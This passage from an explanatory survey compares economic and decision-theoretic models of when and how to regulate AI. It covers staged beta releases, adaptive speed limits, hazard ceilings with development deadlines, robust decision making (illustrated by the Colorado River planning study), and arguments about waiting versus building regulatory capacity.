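(The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the last denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9, a planner with no prospect of learning should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If using AI reveals whether it is harmful, the cutoff rises to 39 percent. A planner who expects a loss in the first period may still want to use AI widely, because the information can be worth more than the loss.

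If the planner can't withdraw AI, the chance to learn from using it can favor more caution or less, depending on how worried the planner already is. A planner who thinks AI is probably worth using should start more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, because every use that begins now will continue even if AI proves harmful. But a planner who is slightly too worried to use it may want to start on a small scale, hoping to gain enough confidence to expand.

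This is a reasonable way to think about harms that a society can suffer for a while and then stop. Gans had in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he notes are similar to the harms people feared from the internet. The approach is much less suitable for catastrophes. If the damage is 100 instead of 4, the cutoff for full use falls from 39 percent to just under 2 percent, even though the planner can still withdraw AI afterward. Waiting for an epidemic is also an unacceptable way to find out whether a model helps people start one.

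The model also makes harm unusually hard to detect, since a test on 1 percent of users has only a 1 percent chance of revealing it. For some harms, a small trial would have a much better chance. Gans himself proposes small-scale experiments in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) to identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

He also suggests that governments make it easier to change course by funding kinds of AI that are falling behind in the market, so that a replacement exists if the leading kind proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where the US Navy's choice of light-water reactors for submarines led private companies to build the same type, while other designs lagged behind. Collingridge drew the same lesson from nuclear power. Gans later qualified this advice in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), where he finds that spending more on the leading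 technology can sometimes be better, because that technology may become useful enough to keep despite its harms.

That later paper also finds that making firms pay for the harm they cause often works better than restricting a technology in advance. A ban applies whether or not the technology turns out to be harmful, while a firm facing liability can weigh the chance of harm and adjust as it learns more. But liability only works this way if the firm's estimate of the harm is about right.

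### When developers and regulators disagree

Suppose a product will earn its developer a profit of 30, and the regulator expects it to do 40 of harm to others. If the developer will have to pay for the harm and agrees with the regulator's estimate, it will keep the product off the market. If it expects only 20 of harm, it will release the product. Damages may punish that mistake afterward without preventing it.

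*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds its model around this disagreement. It assumes that developers are at least as optimistic about their products as society is, and that regulators can't observe what developers believe. In the first of two periods, the developer can release a product to everyone or run a *beta test*, a release to a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal whether the product is harmful, but it exposes the public to more of the possible harm. In the second period, the developer releases the product or withdraws it.

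Small tests can be quite informative in this model. The chance that a test gives an answer is (m/k)^e, where m is the number of users, k is the number needed to guarantee an answer, and e is a number between 0 and 1. If e is 0.5 and k is the whole population, a test on 1 percent of people has a 10 percent chance of giving an answer, compared with 1 percent in Gans's model.

The best size for the test depends on the ratio of the expected future value of what it could reveal to the expected net harm from one more user today. With the figures just given, the best share of the population to include is the square of half this ratio. A regulator who puts the ratio at 0.2 would want to test the product on 1 percent of the population. A more optimistic developer, who thinks the product will probably pass the test, might put the ratio at 0.4 and choose 4 percent.

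Charging developers in advance for expected harm makes them account for harm to other people, but they still overrate the chance that a test will go well and so test on too many people. A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, but developers have an incentive to claim to be pessimistic because pessimists would pay less. The best available tax in the first period is therefore a single rate that suits the average developer and leads others to run tests that are too large or too small.

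Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the number of users instead. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release, which is justified if the benefit to one more user exceeds the expected harm to everyone from that use. Otherwise, it requires a beta test with a limited number of users, then either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. In their model, this produces the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, because every developer is optimistic enough to release the product to as many users as the limit allows. The approach also works when a company is too small to pay for the damage it might cause, whereas liability fails in that case even if everyone agrees about the risks.

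The argument contrasts hard limits with smooth incentives more than rules with taxes. A tax that took all of a developer's revenue from users beyond the permitted number would have the same effect as the limit. In the second period even an ordinary tax works, since the regulator can set it high enough to make a harmful product unprofitable.

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that companies would limit a release in order to learn about risks to society. The researchers now point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 before wider deployment. This shows that a staged release is practical, but it is weaker evidence for requiring one by law, since Anthropic chose to do it.

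The model's weakest point is its definition of the best outcome, which is based on the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the policy withholds useful products but still counts as a success in the model. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that taxes on actual harm can work well when courts can enforce payment and developers know much more than regulators. They also warn that large companies might capture the approval process.

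Their treatment of irreversible releases is also too simple. It leaves out the second period, so the regulator can only approve a product immediately or forbid it. In practice, the regulator could test the product in a laboratory for a year and then decide. That option matters most for models that anyone can download, because a beta test of such a model is itself a permanent release.

### Why the models disagree

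The models lead to conflicting advice because they rest on different assumptions about where knowledge comes from and whether society can undo a mistake. Gans's framework can represent both differences. The table shows how widely society should use AI in the first period. It uses the earlier figures (a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9 on the second period) and adds the assumption that a laboratory study has a 50 percent chance of detecting a real danger.

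| Chance that AI is harmful | Learn from use, can withdraw | Learn from use, can't withdraw | Learn in the lab, can withdraw | Learn in the lab, can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full use | Full use | Full use | Full use |
| 20% | Full use | 69% | Full use | None |
| 27% | Full use | 45% | None | None |
| 35% | Full use | None | None | None |
| 50% | None | None | None | None |

At a 20 percent chance of harm, people who agree on every number can still disagree about whether to recommend full use or none. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions are closest to the last column, although only some sectors become stuck in their model. Gans's argument for faster adoption is strongest in the first column of results. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that society can withdraw the product, but small tests are more informative in their model, so the best choice is often a level of use between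 none and full. Gans considers their beta tests close to lab learning, while Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, classify their paper as learning by doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning and recommend a cap on how fast a technology can spread, adjusted as evidence arrives.

AI policy has to cover systems that differ in how much tests can reveal before release and in whether the developer can undo the release. Researchers can test whether a model finds software flaws or gives useful advice about pathogens before anyone outside the company uses it, and a developer that lets people download the model can't take it back. Those conditions favor waiting for the test results. Many problems with a customer service system will appear only with real customers, and a developer that runs the system on its own servers can switch it off. In that case, a limited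 release provides better evidence than another year of study.

The hardest cases are when people learn about a technology's effects by using it but then can't easily stop. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. If a developer shut one model down, students would switch to another. A trial comparing a few schools that use the models with similar schools that don't could supply much of the evidence while most schools can still decline to adopt them.

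Waiting may also be useful because it gives people time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research or better institutions. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their approach can include this benefit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines pauses in AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. If that research is productive, a pause can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about how dangerous AI was to begin with. Most of that benefit disappears if governments and companies do nothing with the time.

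### Which inputs have been measured

Researchers have measured few of the quantities these models need. The best evidence is on AI's benefits for particular tasks, and even that does not show how much AI will add to economic growth.

| Input | Best available basis |
|---|---|
| Benefits of using AI | Several studies of particular tasks, with the largest gains among less skilled or experienced workers |
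| Extra economic growth | A 2023 forecast of 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year from AI and other automation in the US |
| Chance of a disaster | A survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 percent, which Acemoglu and Lensman doubled to include lesser harms |
| Time until a disaster | Assumed to average 20 years |
| Size of the damage | Assumed to be one to five times a sector's output |
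| Share of sectors unable to switch back | Assumed to be half |
| How much a test reveals as more people take part | No estimate |
| Gap between developers' and regulators' beliefs | Public disagreement among experts, but no measure of what developers privately believe |

The harm from regulation is just as uncertain. Gans cites a study of medical implants that measured a 35 percent fall in patenting after it became possible that product liability would be extended. This suggests that even the prospect of a rule can discourage innovation. But the finding may not apply to AI, and a fall in patents does not show how many useful products patients lost.

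Some estimates of particular dangers are more informative than the general figures in the table. For instance, a regulator could use Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk directly in the two-period example.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge the "huge amount of uncertainty" about their inputs, so 40 or 60 years is not a recommended schedule. The models are more useful for identifying which facts would change a decision. In the two-period example, a government unsure about the chance of danger could safely wait if it knew that almost all the harm would come late, provided that a late rule would work. If it knew instead that a rule imposed little burden and was easy to repeal, it could act without settling the argument about timelines.

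The easiest missing input to study is probably how quickly tests reveal harm as the number of users grows. Developers already release some models in stages, so they could record which problems appeared among the first thousand users, which appeared only among the first million, and which ones earlier laboratory tests had missed. They could also report how often they managed to withdraw a feature or model after finding a problem, and how many customers then switched to a similar product.

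## Choosing rules without agreed probabilities

Every model of early and late regulation needs a figure for the chance that AI is dangerous, and informed people's estimates run from close to zero to well over half. Few of the people a government consulted would accept an average of their estimates. A rule that is best on average when danger has a 10 percent chance may also be disastrous if the danger is real. Some researchers therefore look for a rule with an acceptable result in every future that nobody can rule out, rather than the rule with the best average result.

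### Worst cases and regret

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, divide the choice of a policy without agreed probabilities into two steps. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is to discard any policy if another does at least as well in every possible future and better in at least one. The second is to choose among the remaining policies, for which they find reasonable methods but no single best one.

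Suppose a government is choosing among three policies, and AI may turn out to be harmless, moderately harmful or very harmful. A testing rule costs 10 and strict licensing costs 60. The table shows society's total loss in each future, which is the cost of the rule plus any harm it fails to prevent.

| Policy | AI is harmless | AI is moderately harmful | AI is very harmful | Largest loss | Largest regret |
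|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 40 | 400 | 400 | 250 |
| Testing rule | 10 | 20 | 160 | 160 | 10 |
| Strict licensing | 60 | 60 | 150 | 150 | 60 |

The government can't discard any of the three, because each does best in one future. Under the *worst-case* criterion, it compares the policies by their largest loss and chooses strict licensing. (Economists call this *max-min*, because with gains instead of losses the aim is to maximize the minimum.)

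A policy's *regret* in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have caused in that future. If AI proves harmless, strict licensing has a regret of 60, because having no rule would have caused no loss. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret chooses the testing rule.

The two criteria disagree because the worst-case one uses only the losses if AI is very harmful, which are 10 lower under licensing. It leaves out the extra loss of 50 from licensing if AI is harmless. An official who trusted probabilities might choose a third policy. With a 95 percent chance that AI is harmless, 4 percent that it is moderately harmful and 1 percent that it is very harmful, having no rule gives the lowest average loss, 5.6 against 11.9 for the testing rule.

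A government that minimizes its largest regret may also switch between two rules because a third option was added, even if it rejects the third. Suppose someone proposes a complete halt, which prevents all harm and costs 90 in every future. The best possible result when AI is very harmful improves from 150 to 90, so the testing rule's largest regret rises from 10 to 70. Licensing's stays at 60, and the halt's is 90. The government should now switch from testing to licensing, although it has learned nothing new about either. Anyone who uses regret therefore has to defend the list of options as well as the numbers.

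The worst-case criterion makes the most sense when one outcome is so bad that differences among the others hardly matter. The regret criterion suits a government that is almost as worried about overreacting as about doing too little.

### A speed limit on technology

A regulator also has to decide how fast a company may expand a technology that the company understands better than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result across everything the company might know. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and in each period the company chooses how far to scale it up and can never scale it back down. The company sees all of the regulator's evidence and may have more of its own. It also gives less weight to harm, relative to gains, than society does, perhaps because it pays for only half of any damage.

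The regulator can tax the firm, subsidize it or cap the scale of its technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap with no tax below it, which they call an *adaptive speed limit*. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. The cap can rise as evidence arrives but can never fall, because the technology can't shrink.

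Suppose, for example, that at a share *l* of full scale, a safe technology brings society a benefit of 2*l* − *l*² per period, while a dangerous one does damage of 4*l*². At full scale, the benefit is 1 and the damage is 4. There are two periods, the second counts 0.9 times as much as the first, and the chance of danger is 20 percent. A regulator that expected to learn nothing would cap the technology at 50 percent of full scale. If it expected evidence before the second period to show whether the technology was dangerous, it would start with a cap of 34 percent, because it could raise the cap later but could not reverse growth it had already allowed. In the second period, it would allow full scale if the technology proved safe and no further growth if it proved dangerous.

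Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this cap. According to the first, no other policy has a better worst-case result. This holds when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, and also when it doesn't know exactly what the firm wants. The second theorem says that, among the policies that do equally well against both unknowns, the cap is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. (The proof requires a finite number of possible scales.)

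The argument for the first theorem begins with a firm that has no private knowledge. The regulator can then do no better than the plan it would follow if it were in charge, so no policy can guarantee more than the value of that plan. The cap never does worse than that. If the firm expands to the limit in every period, it carries out the regulator's own plan. If it stops short, it has either seen bad news or is waiting for news, and society benefits from its caution.

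That last step depends on the firm being more eager to expand than society is. Suppose each extra unit of scale brings a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and damage of 4 if it isn't, and the firm pays for half the damage. If there is nothing more to learn, the firm stops expanding once it puts the chance of danger above one third, while society would want it to stop at one fifth. So whenever the firm chooses to stop, society would want it to stop too, but when the chance is between one fifth and one third, only the cap restrains the firm.

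The second theorem rules out policies that set the same limit but reward the firm for moving toward it. Such a policy can still keep the worst-case guarantee. But once it is under way, the regulator would do better to remove the reward, because the firm would then be more willing to stop after bad news. The regulator has no such incentive to change a plain cap.

An earlier model, from *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), helps explain why a cap is safer than an ordinary tax. In this model, the firm learns only by developing the technology further. The policy with the best guarantee is a fixed fee at the start, no additional tax as development proceeds, and a hard quota at the end. The fee is included because this model, unlike the later one, counts tax revenue as a benefit to society. If the regulator instead taxes each unit of development, society's possible loss has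 no limit, because some harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic. Each step without a disaster raises the firm's confidence just enough for it to pay the tax and continue, when a regulator with the same evidence would stop.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their quota to a regulatory sandbox whose boundary moves as the regulator learns. The boundary should depend only on the regulator's own beliefs, which makes in-house expertise valuable. If the regulator learns nothing, the firm must stay inside the original boundary, however much the firm itself discovers.

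Both models also assume that the regulator knows how much good or harm the technology would do at each scale, can observe and enforce the scale, and starts with the same estimate of the probability of danger as the firm. The worst case covers what the firm knows and wants, but not how dangerous the technology is, so a government that adopted a speed limit would still have to settle that question. In the two-period example, a regulator that initially put the chance of danger at 10 percent would set the first cap at 54 percent of full scale instead of 34 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide where to set the limit and how to enforce it.

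The models also include only one firm. If several firms competed, one firm's caution might leave room for another to expand, so the regulator would need to limit their combined scale.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Some proposals for regulating frontier AI rely on *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing companies' development of AI above a given capability level to allow more time for safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a government can promise when it doesn't know how productive that research will be.

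In Li Gan's model, a government commits to two limits. The first caps the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The second prevents any milestone in AI development from arriving more than a year late, so that a rival country can't take the lead. The government has to stay within both limits at every level of research productivity it can't rule out.

The model starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, most of it in the last three months. Li Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the rate at which catastrophe arrives if it hasn't happened yet. Without any safety research, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would arrive in about 11 days on average. The ceiling on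 the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month.

The final model's hazard is therefore about 57 times the ceiling, and safety research must halve it about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, a lab that devoted all its compute to safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or at least 17.2 months in total (calculated before rounding). The deadline leaves 30 months, made up of the 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2/30). If it were half as productive, the halvings would take about 34 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

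This calculation is generous, because a lab that spends everything on safety never builds the next model. Li Gan therefore adds a plan that a lab could follow. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for the first year, then follows the original 18-month development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development that would have needed half of the old total needs only an eighth of the new one, and the lab can spend the other seven eighths on safety. This plan satisfies both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

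| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out | Can it guarantee both promises? | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | Loss to customers over five years | Loss to customers over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Nobody knows | – | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with a year of safety research first | 8% | 13% | All |
| 1.00 (as assumed) | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

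Keeping the figure to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, would leave customers with no AI services for 30 months. Their five-year loss looks small only because services become so much more valuable after that. If better evidence let a government rule out productivity below the assumed level, the guarantee would cause less than a third of the five-year loss that customers would bear if the government had to allow for productivity of 0.69.

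The hazard ceiling alone does not keep total risk low. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan has a much lower total risk because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. If total risk is what matters, a government should cap it, as Li Gan also suggests.

One proposal would fix how labs divide their compute by requiring minimum shares for customers and for safety research. Under that rule, the productivity of safety research would affect the risk but not the dates of AI milestones. If the research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because labs would spend longer running dangerous models. A ceiling would instead hold the monthly risk steady and let the milestones come later. One version would delay development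 by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. The deadline allows a delay of only one year.

In the main scenario, a one-year pause that moves research compute into safety helps most if it starts immediately, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early on becomes outdated, the best time to start is after about nine months. The benefit of waiting is small, however, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe compared with 30 percent for an immediate start. Neither pause would keep the monthly hazard under the ceiling.

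All these percentages depend on the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project, whose pacing proposals Li Gan set out to analyze. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of acceptable delay. It also guessed that a cap on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Li Gan used that guess to infer the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Median forecasts of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, at 5 to 10 percent.

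Li Gan finds the same 0.57 when the full-speed risk is only 5, 10 or 25 percent, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the final model's hazard would be only about four times the ceiling. By the same arithmetic, the minimum productivity would fall to about 0.2. The figure of 57 is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. The method is more useful, because it shows what a government would need to measure to know whether it could keep its promises.

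### Searching for the conditions of failure

Li Gan's model has one main unknown, and a short calculation shows where the promises fail. Most policies face many unknowns, so analysts have to find the failures by simulation. *Robust decision making* (RDM), which RAND researchers have used since the early 2000s, does this systematically by starting with a proposed policy and looking for futures in which it would fail. Lempert (2025) writes in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that starting from a prediction instead can undermine trust.

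One of the largest applications concerned the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. Nobody knows how much water it will carry as the climate warms. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river began studying whether it could meet their needs through 2060.

They first agreed on what they wanted, what they could do and what they didn't know. They focused mainly on keeping enough water flowing from the upper basin to the lower basin and keeping Lake Mead's water level above 1,000 feet. The analysts combined a wide range of possible river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operations, which gave 23,508 futures. They then simulated the current way of managing the river in each future, month by month, with a model the bureau already used for planning.

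The third step was to search the results for what the failures had in common. The lower basin's failures came when flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Officials who disagreed about climate models could now discuss two measurable quantities. The historical record also contained such conditions, so nobody could dismiss them as far-fetched.

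The states and the bureau then revised the policy and tested it again. They assembled four packages of measures, including conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Each year, a simulated manager checked the lake levels and the previous five years of flow, and added the next measure on the list when these fell below set thresholds. In futures with a declining water supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package designed around environmental goals cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year and protected the lake less well. The states have since gone ahead with the measures that carried the least regret.

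A follow-up analysis compared these adaptive plans with two fixed ones. Keeping the current policy caused the most regret in dry futures, and adopting every measure at once caused the most in wet ones. The adaptive plans did reasonably well in both, although they led to too little construction in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a few years of flow don't reliably predict the next few decades.

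The same analysis reintroduced probabilities at the end. It found that if a severe decline in supply had about a 30 percent chance, the measures in the study would probably be insufficient, and the region would need more drastic ones such as water markets. An official who put the chance at 5 percent and one who put it at 20 percent would not need to settle their disagreement, since both figures lead to the same choice. RDM's greatest practical advantage is probably that people have to agree only on which side of a threshold the probability lies.

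### What exists for AI

Nobody seems to have published a full RDM study of rules on AI development. The closest is *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report that tests 81 packages of incentives for and against automation across thousands of simulated futures. The futures differ in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how well different tasks complement one another. The best packages for every objective strongly encouraged improvements to work that machines already do. How far to encourage the automation of new tasks depended mainly on how difficult those tasks were to automate and how quickly automation would spread without help. Sytsma uses the right method, measuring regret and looking for the thresholds at which policies stop working, but the study covers economic growth and inequality rather than safety rules.

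RAND also studied when to allow driverless cars on the road. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compares 500 scenarios for how the cars might arrive, spread and improve. One policy allowed them once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the alternatives waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The earlier start could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. The study tests a timing rule for one use of AI, but its conclusion doesn't carry over to frontier models, because car crashes are frequent enough to count and a single faulty car can't destroy a country.

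Research on more severe risks has produced proposals but few results. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments draw up a broad set of AI scenarios, list the capabilities they would need in each, and give priority to capabilities that would help in many scenarios and to cheap protection against the worst ones. The paper suggests using RDM to make these choices but doesn't carry out an RDM study. It warns that without an explicit process, governments may simply react to whichever risk is getting attention.

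In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) estimates what a country would lose by using AI only as a tool for human workers and forgoing autonomous agents until 2045. To justify that loss, the other benefits of restraint, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. A robust decision making study of strict rules could use such estimates for the rules' economic costs.

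The benefits of AI rules are harder to model. The Colorado study had a working simulation of the river and a long record of its flow, but nobody has a tested model of how much harm an AI licensing law or testing requirement would prevent. RDM can use a model that predicts poorly, because the method is meant to expose weaknesses, but the model must include the main ways a rule could fail. If it leaves out the possibility that companies move abroad, for instance, no number of simulations will reveal that weakness.

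A narrower study of a single rule, such as a compute threshold for mandatory testing, looks feasible now. Analysts could vary how fast compute grows, how quickly training becomes more efficient and how many developers stay just below the threshold, then search for the conditions in which it misses most of the capable models or covers hundreds of harmless ones. GovAI's forecasts of how many models will exceed each level of compute would be a good starting point. A legislature could use the results without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

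### Which futures to admit

A weakness of worst-case reasoning is that the answer depends on which futures are on the list. In the table of three policies, a government that removes the future in which AI is very harmful switches from strict licensing to the testing rule. It also switches if it keeps that future and adds one in which licensing lets a reckless rival take the lead, at a loss of 500. An official who wants a particular answer can get it by adding or removing a future. Excluding a future has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so people who disagree about probabilities will also disagree about which futures to list.

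The same problem is starker in Li Gan's model. If the government can't rule out that safety research achieves almost nothing, it can't guarantee any limit on the hazard lower than what the final model would pose without protection.

Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory deals with "known unknowns", because the person deciding has to specify the possible states of the world in advance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that specifying them all is impossible for frontier AI, since people haven't yet imagined many of the possible harms and benefits.

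Defenders can reply that averaging has the same weakness, since it also starts from a list of futures and leaves out any harm that nobody has thought of. Averaging has the further weakness of requiring a probability for each future. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers averages, but it doesn't tell a government where to stop.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) offers a more disciplined way to draw the boundary. The method, *partial identification*, keeps every possibility consistent with the data and with assumptions people find credible. Suppose a regulator asks 100 companies whether safety tests have ever uncovered a serious flaw in their products. Seventy reply, and 14 of them say yes. If the other 30 resemble those that replied, 20 percent of the companies have found a flaw. Without that assumption, the share could be anything from 14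 percent, if none of the 30 found a flaw, to 44 percent, if all of them did.

A government using this method would consider the whole range from 14 to 44 percent and ignore a claim of 60 percent, which the data rule out. It could narrow the range to 17 to 23 percent by assuming that the silent companies' rate is within 10 percentage points of the others', but the narrower range will persuade only people who accept that assumption. Manski thinks researchers too readily report a single confident number because it brings them more attention than a range.

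Partial identification works well for questions like this one, where there is some data. For the largest risks from AI, existing data rule out very little, and the range of probabilities they allow for losing control of a future system may be too wide to guide a choice. Someone then has to judge which possibilities to consider, and that judgment is hard to distinguish from a rough estimate of probability.

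RDM handles the difficulty better by postponing it. Analysts test a policy against many more futures than anyone considers likely, find the conditions under which it fails, and only then ask whether those conditions are plausible enough to justify changing the policy. People who could never agree on a complete list may still agree about one specific condition, especially if it has occurred before, as it had on the Colorado River.

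Analysts can accidentally reintroduce probabilities at this stage if they count the futures in which a policy succeeds. Sytsma defines robustness as the probability of achieving a desired outcome across the scenarios. But a policy that succeeds in 80 percent of simulated futures does not have an 80 percent chance of success, because the analysts chose the futures for variety, not likelihood. Simulating twice as many droughts would change the score without changing how likely a drought is. The conditions that lead to failure are more informative than the score, and officials can monitor some of them after the rule takes effect.

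## Act now, prepare or wait

Few people who advise governments on AI run simulations or write down models. Many rely on the idea of option value, but they use it to support opposite policies. Delaying a law lets a government decide later not to regulate, or to regulate differently once it knows more, while restraining AI development preserves the option to halt it. Protecting one of these options may mean losing the other.

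### Waiting

In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies option value to legislation, using the finance term *real option* (a right to invest without a duty to do so). He thinks a legislature that rewrites its rules for each new product will often write bad ones, so people are wrong to conclude from the pacing problem, in which technology advances faster than the law, that the law must catch up. He would rather legislatures wait to see where problems arise, and count lost flexibility as a disadvantage of acting now.

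AI would still be regulated if governments waited to pass new laws. Rinehart points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and agencies and courts can also use discrimination law, consumer protection and product recalls. He concedes that waiting creates uncertainty for companies, which is one reason large technology firms ask for federal rules. But he thinks hurried state laws could leave everyone worse off than the uncertainty does.

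Supporters of *permissionless innovation*, such as the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock (2026) reject that position in *Radical Optionality* but find some of the history behind it persuasive. Heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably deprived the world of cheap, clean energy and led to many early deaths from air pollution. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

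The same history includes nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy. Winter and Bullock infer that people who favor permissionless innovation usually do so because they doubt, without saying so, that AI will ever be that powerful. Waiting is reasonable for someone who expects only better chatbots, but anyone who expects AI to have large military uses has to explain who will control it.

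The option to regulate later can also expire, and Rinehart doesn't discuss when it might. If much of the harm comes early, or a late law works badly, a government that waits may have little left to decide. He answers critics who think the risks are too great by saying that existing law already provides strong tools, that speculative risks are a matter for the federal government, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention." Existing law is a good answer for a hiring system that discriminates, because a court can compensate the victims, but a poor one for a catastrophe, since recalls and lawsuits mostly come after the damage. And a government can't detect a dangerous model inside a company unless someone tests it or the company has to report on it. Federal law required neither when Rinehart wrote in February 2025, so his point about detection is an argument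 for some early legislation.

### Preparing

Winter and Bullock, who both work at LawAI, want that kind of legislation. They would have governments avoid overregulating in the short term while building up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if they ever need to. They call this *radical optionality*. Bullock (2026) describes it as a guiding philosophy for LawAI's work, including its choice of research projects and of bills to comment on. The case rests on four assumptions:

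1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

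The fourth assumption makes preparation urgent. If an agency needs three years to hire specialists and set up secure testing, but transformative AI arrives with one year's warning, an agency that waits for the warning will be two years late, whatever rules it wants to write. The first assumption requires only a real possibility, so someone who puts the chance at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent can support the same preparations.

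Under the program, developers would first publish their safety policies and report more sensitive matters, such as test results and security measures, to a federal agency. Auditors would later check whether companies follow their own plans. Employees could warn the government about serious dangers without risking their jobs, even if their company had broken no law. Governments would also pay for model testing, help companies protect their models from theft, and hire far more experts. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on these measures, because they think the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing is worth funding.

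Winter and Bullock also claim that the program would barely hinder innovation. The evidence for this is fairly good for reporting. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department roughly one email every few months. Some companies suggested changes to the details and stressed secure handling, but none of those affected objected to the basic idea. (The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.) The claim is weaker for audits, which Winter and Bullock admit are more burdensome. They also don't estimate what the whole program would cost companies. The 95 percent argument needs care too, because a measure with a small chance of helping may have a larger chance of doing harm. They would exclude measures they expect to backfire, but their second assumption implies that those are hard to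 identify.

Radical optionality also distinguishes delaying regulation from committing to delay it. A legislature that delays can still act the next year, but one that passes a moratorium makes a long commitment under the same uncertainty that was its reason to delay. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An early version would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. Congress probably would not have returned to the subject soon, since it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

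Libertarians will object that agencies with new powers look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected officials can supervise the agencies, and that powers to collect reports and run tests are not easily abused. They deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their program. They warn of a contract dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be using authorities meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic, though the same powers could be valuable in a real emergency. A commenter on Bullock's article thought it would also be very hard to build an expert staff at the Federal Trade Commission, because the Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026, that the president can fire its members at will.

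People who think danger is close make the opposite complaint, that a government could hire excellent staff and receive every report, then find it no longer has any effective way to act.

### Keeping a halt possible

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the agenda of 400 questions, examines that possibility in *The Closing Window* (2026). He asks whether major governments could still restrict frontier AI development enough if they came to see further development as an unacceptable risk.

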